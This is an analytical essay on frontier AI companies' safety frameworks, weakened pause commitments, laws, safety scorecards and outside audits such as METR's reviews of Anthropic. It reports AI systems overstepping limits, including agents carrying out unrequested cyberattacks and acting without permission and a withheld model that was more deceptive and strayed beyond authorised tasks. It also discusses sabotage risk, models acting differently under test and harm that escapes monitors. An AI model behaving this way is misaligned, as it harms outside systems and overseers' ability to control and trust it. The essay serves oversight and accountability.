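OpenAI attached conditions to its commitments before Anthropic did. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those it rated high or lower. The 2025 version replaced these limits with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is stricter than anything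 Anthropic promises about a careless rival.

OpenAI has since announced, in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), that its Astra model had met the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest threshold in the company's own framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required staff to halt development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards together with the rating, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating. The threshold therefore led to stronger safeguards rather than a lasting halt. That is how a framework is supposed to work if the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

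Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add further checks to keep the model below the dangerous level. In the 2025 version of this policy, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether others did the same. It argued that safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies have them. Anthropic made this change about a year later, for a similar reason.

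Meta's 2025 framework required staff to stop developing a model that reached its critical level, but a model could reach that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model might not count if people could already get the same help from a competitor's. This condition was part of the threshold from the beginning, though a casual reader could easily miss it. Meta reasoned that a model adds little danger if it gives people nothing they couldn't find elsewhere.

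Outside reviewers judged the companies more harshly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, which it called "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, but the companies' own documents support its description of the general trend. No launch decision is publicly known to have depended on the conditions about rivals, so it isn't clear how generously the companies would interpret them.

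### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's best-known safety promise, made in July 2023, was to spend a fifth of its computing power over four years on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received anything near a fifth and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

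If OpenAI had provided the computing power at an even pace, the team would have received about a fifth of the promised amount in its ten months. OpenAI could reply that it never promised an even pace, that the four years don't end until July 2027, and that safety work by other teams should count. The promise was vague enough to allow these interpretations, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle the matter. Still, this is the closest of these cases to a plainly broken promise, because OpenAI didn't announce a change of mind and, if Fortune's sources were right, didn't provide the computing power.

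### Models held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the two companies held back more visibly than ever before. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the website ai-today.org.

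On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company said the model hadn't quite met its safety standard. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI did what a safety framework calls for when it tested a finished model, disliked the result and kept it off the market. The setback was real but limited, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

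On the day of that announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. This would move the decision earlier, when a company has spent less on the model. It would also cover models intended only for internal use.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and that with the right choices people can make them "very small". On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until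 it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Anthropic's CEO revealed a training delay in an essay published less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A newly listed company has reasons not to announce that its next product will be late, so the delay is some evidence of its commitment to safety. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause nine months before the delay, and its written policy doesn't seem to have required one. Perhaps the promise mattered less than critics thought. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed standard by which to object.

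Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would make little sense if the pause were only for show. Anthropic could mostly answer the first question by letting its embedded evaluators confirm what its computers were doing in those weeks.

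### How much time the delays buy

A delay can cost a company a lot of money without postponing danger by much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, including further training of its existing models.

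The 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company maintains it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI), and also tested the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every company.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
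| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

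The waits delay progress so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from one model of AI progress, so they would share its mistakes. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of one year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50.

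These estimates leave out part of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the improvement is worth having even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date. Companies may also need practice with short waits before they can manage longer ones, as Lifland says of the 14-day rule. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but that promise depends on the company reaching a conclusion that would end its business.

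### What the staff think

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

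Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, especially since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed their names to a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. The statement says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which supports the companies' explanation for their retreats. It also suggests that leaders who wanted to hold back would have the support of many employees.

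Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping their strongest models for internal use. A company that did this could honestly say it had refused to release a dangerous model while running that model on its own computers every day. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

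### What the law requires

A voluntary promise is easier to trust if breaking it has legal consequences, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates some. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it uses, and how it decides whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. The law requires the company to follow its framework and forbids false or misleading statements about how it manages these risks. It also protects staff who report a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to give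 them an anonymous way to do so.

SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to pause. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have made its February change legally by explaining the change, which it did. Anthropic also covers SB 53's specific requirements in separate documents, so breaking the *Responsible Scaling Policy* wouldn't automatically break the law. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year.

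European law goes further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it meets them. They write the criteria themselves, but the European Commission can question them. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For the same company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about a launch.

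The Code also requires signatories to make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risk, and to give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of such a culture resemble lessons from studies of aircraft carriers and the Columbia inquiry. Leaders explain the framework to their staff, employees can challenge decisions, and risk assessors are independent enough to give unwelcome answers. Another example is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to.

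The Code lists these as signs of a healthy culture but doesn't require signatories to publish survey results. If signatories published them, outsiders could see how many employees share the fears Mills's sources described, and whether that number rises as a launch approaches.

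## Can a developer be judged from what it publishes?

Without published staff surveys, outsiders comparing AI companies must rely on safety frameworks, technical documents, news reports and whatever else the companies choose to tell them. Two nonprofits publish scores based on this material. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on almost all their safety work, while SaferAI scores only their written safety frameworks.

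### How the AI Safety Index works

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute's staff chose companies that had highly ranked models and were still investing in new ones, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. They stopped gathering evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect anything that happened later.

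Most of the evidence is public, including policies, research papers, test results and journalism. The staff also sent every company a 35-question survey, mostly about matters companies seldom discuss openly, such as how they use new models internally and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

The indicators fall into six domains. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in only the domains that matched their expertise. The grading scale described absolute standards, so all of the companies could have passed or all could have failed, but reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

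| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
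| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The lowest grades are for existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, and its safety research. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. Those three scored above the rest mainly because they did more research and gave outside researchers more support.

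Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade. A reader who worries mainly about loss of control might make it half of the grade, which would cut Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by about 40%, since both companies have the same letter grade in that domain. They might also leave out military contracts, which reviewers considered under current harms.

### Comparing summer with winter

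The institute's previous edition, from December 2025, covered all of these companies except Mistral. Since then, Meta has risen from D to D+, while OpenAI has dropped from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. The other three have kept the same letter grades.

Some of these changes may be tiny. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The institute's report lists the company as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. If the boundaries were the same in winter, OpenAI's score fell by between 0.02 and 0.42 points. Meta's rise could also be as small as 0.02. Only xAI and DeepSeek clearly moved by more than a third of a point.

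The institute also changed its method, adding two indicators under current harms, one for military use and one for serious incidents and how the company responded. A company could get a lower grade in that domain without having changed anything. The panel went from eight reviewers to seven, one of them new, and a new reviewer weighs the indicators differently. In its survey, the institute asked more detailed questions about how independent a company's outside testers were.

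xAI had answered earlier surveys but didn't answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Outsiders can't tell how much of that fall reflects worse safety and how much reflects silence. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more powerful, so a company that stands still can reasonably lose marks. Bad publicity can have a similar effect. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributed a considerable drop in the winter grades for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT.

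### Scoring a safety framework

SaferAI's method depends less on each reviewer's judgment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They ignored all other documents, partly because large companies publish much more than small ones.

The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers finding dangers, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit.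 Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
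| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score for the twelve frameworks was 18%. Scores were low partly because the frameworks were measured against practices that other industries have had decades to develop. But some gaps are basic. Nine frameworks scored zero for looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, and none gave a probability of disaster that the company would accept. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company later removed.

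### How NVIDIA got 75% for its culture

One of the 65 criteria is a strong risk culture. NVIDIA, a chip designer that also builds AI models, scored highest, at 75%. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, researchers and product managers, supported by training and open discussion. It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of danger.

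These are sensible practices, and several resemble what researchers found on aircraft carriers. But the only evidence that NVIDIA follows them is its own written account, because nobody interviewed its engineers or watched a drill. The criterion requires only a commitment to build a strong risk culture, or ingredients of one such as training and drills.

NVIDIA's score for risk culture has little effect on its total. Risk culture is one of three equally weighted criteria for culture. NVIDIA scored 25% for the tone set by its leaders and 10% for encouraging staff to speak up, so its average for culture was about 37%. Culture counts for a tenth of the governance score.

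| Part of governance | NVIDIA's score | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-making | 44% | 25% | 10.9 points |
| Advice and challenge | 35% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| Audit | 0% | 20% | 0 points |
| Oversight by the board or others | 0% | 20% | 0 points |
| Culture | 37% | 10% | 3.7 points |
| Transparency | 37% | 5% | 1.8 points |
| **Governance** | | | **23%** |

Governance is a quarter of the total, so the 75% for risk culture contributes:

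75% × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/4 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

Without it, NVIDIA would score about 15% instead of 16%. A low weight for culture is probably right because the evidence is so weak, though anyone who thinks culture largely determines whether a company is safe will find this weight far too low. The zeros for audit and oversight are more informative, because the company with the best-described culture named nobody independent to check whether the description was true.

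### Good writing and good practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's scores measure what a company has promised. The scores will be too low for a company with strict safety practices but a vague framework, and too high for one that ignores its detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual document about its testing, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

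xAI also shows how far the two indices can disagree about culture. Its framework scored 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic's, partly because the company wrote that it might survey employees about where AI was heading. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI may have changed in the ten months between that framework and the institute's deadline, but the simpler explanation is that its framework was a poor guide to the company.

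A company could raise its SaferAI score a great deal by copying other companies' provisions. One that adopted the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A company at the median could reach about 32%, just behind OpenAI, by copying only the best passages on governance. It would be safer if it then did what it had written, but its score would be the same either way.

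Published promises may be less reliable when they come from companies with less at stake. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scores highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises are easier to publish when nobody is pressing a company to keep them.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can look beyond a company's own documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Reviewers can make this kind of correction only when a journalist, a court or a former employee has made the facts public. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true for most of what happens inside a company. It doesn't grade how well companies protect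 their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it. It also warns that it may undervalue safety culture.

The current harms domain depends most on results, although many of those results are scores on standard tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but each got a C- in this domain, while Meta and xAI have frameworks and got a D- and an F respectively. This is only weak evidence that frameworks don't matter, because they mostly address catastrophes, while this domain mostly covers everyday failures such as harm to children. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business customers to treat the grades as a guide to how a supplier is run, since a good grade doesn't show how a model will behave in a particular product.

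### Whether reviewers agree

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how closely its reviewers agreed. For a rough estimate of the effect of disagreement, suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and each grade typically differs from the consensus by 0.7 points, the distance between a B and a C+. If these differences are independent, they would typically shift the gap between two companies' overall scores by about 0.2 points. Anthropic's lead of 0.65 over Google DeepMind is too large to be explained this way, but OpenAI's lead of 0.27 could easily be. The difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

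Some disagreements about grades come from disagreements about what makes AI safe. One reviewer thought interpretability was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Bowman's proposal depends on the opposite judgement, that a developer can do without reliable prevention if it is good enough at detection. A panel that agreed with Bowman might have graded Anthropic's existential safety more generously on the same evidence. Axios reports a different objection from Mistral, which said the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The objection is reasonable for safeguards, since Mistral's customers can add their own. But a company that releases its models this way can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do at the Seoul summit and still hasn't done.

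At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, governance. Two colleagues then checked the scores, and they all discussed their differences until few remained. This makes the scores consistent with one another but doesn't show that a separate team would have reached the same ones. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third.

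The two indices rank the five companies with frameworks in both almost identically. The only difference is that SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework slightly higher. These rankings aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two indices' absolute ratings differ much more than their rankings. The institute gave Anthropic's framework a B- and SaferAI gave it 34%, though they rated different versions.

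### Companies that report their errors

Both indices depend on disclosure, which can distort a comparison in two opposite ways. The first problem is that the number of errors people know about depends on more than how many a company made:

known errors = errors made × share found × share published

Counting published errors can make a careless developer look better than a careful one. A careful developer might make 10 serious errors in a year, find 80% of them and publish every one it finds, so the public would learn of eight. A careless developer might make 40, find 10% and publish a quarter of those, so the public would learn of one.

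OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing fitted in with its internal use of new models. It said that outside testers had finished only after its staff had been using a model widely for some time. The institute then sensibly recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. The other companies' practices may be as bad or worse, but they received no such criticism because they hadn't answered the question.

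Yet OpenAI also led the risk assessment domain, because it had told reviewers about a wide range of tests. This illustrates the second distortion, which is that companies earn marks for openness itself. Information sharing is a sixth of the overall grade, and reviewers can't give much credit in the other domains for work they don't know about. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall grades. If answering had nothing to do with rank, there would be a one in 126 chance of this happening. Answering may raise a company's grade, or companies with good practices may be more willing to answer. Both are probably true, and the grades don't show how much each contributes.

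Disclosing a serious incident could lower a company's score on one indicator and raise it on another, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, the two would roughly cancel out. A one-point drop on the incident indicator would lower the overall score by about 0.019 points, and a one-point rise on the indicator for reporting incidents would raise it by about 0.017. But reviewers choose their own weights. If one bad incident lowered a company's whole grade for current harms by a point, its overall score would fall by 0.17 points. That is ten times what it would gain by reporting, so executives might reasonably hesitate to disclose the incident.

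Reviewers can reduce the problem by judging how a company responds to incidents. When Alibaba Cloud disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission, reviewers credited it with handling the incident properly. A company that regularly publishes small errors and what it did about them should probably get a better grade than one with nothing to report, unless the second company can show that it looked for errors.

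### Whether grades predict incidents

Neither index has shown that companies with better grades go on to have fewer serious incidents. The institute's grades already include past incidents, so a fair test could use only incidents after June 3. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best grades, have disclosed several cases in which their models attacked or misused outside systems. This doesn't show that less safe companies get better grades, because these two also have some of the most capable models, and Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of records for such incidents.

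Better records would help, but there are too few companies to test convincingly whether rank predicts later incidents. With nine companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. In other industries, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries is only −0.24. Researchers would need about 130 AI companies to have a good chance of detecting a relationship that weak. They could learn more by testing narrower predictions within each company, such as whether a company that commits to outside testing before release finishes it in time.

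### Whether grades change companies

Public grades may be useful even if they are imprecise. The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward companies for putting profits before safety, and that visible comparisons give them a reputational reason to prioritize safety. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company makes a firm commitment, its rivals find it harder to argue that such a commitment is impossible. A company can also use a detailed score to see which parts of its framework to improve.

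Scoring with fixed criteria can expose changes that most readers would miss. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils in its framework with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained these edits, and both lost marks. But SaferAI missed part of Google DeepMind's change, since its summary of the company's strengths still praises the company for those three councils.

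This sort of scrutiny may become more useful as laws take effect. Under California's SB 53, a company risks a fine if it breaks its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A public score that drops when the wording is weakened gives the company a small incentive to make firm commitments.

There is little evidence that companies have changed their practices in response. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now took part, compared with almost none at first. He is not a neutral source, and participation has stopped growing, with five of eight companies answering in winter and five of nine in summer. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works they cite for this is about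 AI companies. One of the four, a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, was presumably cited by mistake.

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune article about the winter grades, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible. By the next edition, Meta had published a more detailed framework, tested its models more and moved up two places, while DeepSeek and xAI had failed. Meta may have responded to the embarrassment, but it also faced new legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which the institute mentions when it describes how companies updated their frameworks. The top-ranked companies weakened their promises to pause even though reviewers had been grading them for more than a year.

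The clearest case of a scorer influencing a company is G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write and later scored. SaferAI's help probably improved the framework, and it shows that some companies will accept detailed advice. But a better framework doesn't show that G42's staff follow it. Similarly, NVIDIA's description of its safety drills doesn't show that the company carries them out, although someone with access could check in an afternoon by asking when the last drill took place, who took part and what the company changed afterwards.

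## What can assessors learn from inside a developer?

Assessors with private access can compare a company's claims about its safety work with the records its staff produced while doing it. Training logs show what a grader received and what it rewarded, so they can reveal unintended faults, such as a grader being given the model's chain of thought. Decision logs show who approved a launch, which results that person had seen and whether anyone objected. Employees can tell an interviewer whether people still follow the written procedure when a deadline is close. Access to unreleased models matters because staff may already rely on a system far more capable than anything outsiders can test.

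All of this evidence has gaps. A log contains only what someone thought to record, an employee may be badly informed or loyal to the developer, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Assessors therefore learn most when they check the same claim in several ways.

### How much auditors take on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. At higher levels, auditors see more information and accept fewer claims without checking them.

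| Level | What auditors get | What they take on trust | Feasible when (estimated in January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months with versions of one AI system, plus some internal information about it | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months with one or more systems, samples of training logs, decision records and interviews across departments | That the parts they sample are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
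| 3: high | Years of full access to every model, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks of hardware and software by several independent teams, with surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

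The dates for the two highest levels are little more than guesses, because they were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think an agreement between the United States and China might need level 4, because each side would expect the other to cheat.

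Level 2 matters most for judging competence because it is meant to catch negligence, sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice. As far as anyone can tell, most known errors in training and testing at frontier developers have been honest mistakes. Auditors at this level rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they are examining is the one the company uses. The invented company in the first section needed that second check. Someone who suspects deliberate deception would want at least level 3.

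### Why auditors should look at the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Auditors may study the public product while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. They may test a system correctly, but an engineer may then connect it to a new tool the following week. Components that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help with it after software has split the request into small steps. A company may also guard its public product well but leave the files that contain the model exposed. A thief who copied those files could run the model without the product's safeguards.

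For these reasons, they want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a company can't account for some of its computing power, it may be hiding a training run or may have lost track of what its staff are doing. Auditors should also find out who wrote the documents they receive and what incentives those people had.

A small team that assesses everything will examine most of it only briefly. Companies also change so quickly that a finding can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and using automated checks to detect changes to the models and the software around them.

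### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2025, METR began its first review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft of its argument that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging Anthropic or others. The team also saw an internal critique of the draft, sample data from tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't passed a threshold for autonomy.

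METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It then sought interviews with employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models' effective computing power had grown. The review therefore depended heavily on good faith. Answers given in good faith could still be wrong, as METR found when its follow-up questions exposed the misunderstanding about chains of thought.

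METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do harmful things by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

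In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, generally clear. Its May review of the company's risk report was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR concluded that this section of the report didn't adequately support that claim.

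According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey results were weak evidence because too few people answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

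A unanimous result from a small survey can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. The company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all its researchers would say yes. If one of the 20 had instead left the question blank but would have said yes, that limit would rise to about 22%.

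METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because by May it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. That is only partly reassuring, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion from poor evidence may use the same method on a more dangerous model and get the wrong answer.

The next report came closer to that situation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put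 the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

### When assessors depend on the company's own data

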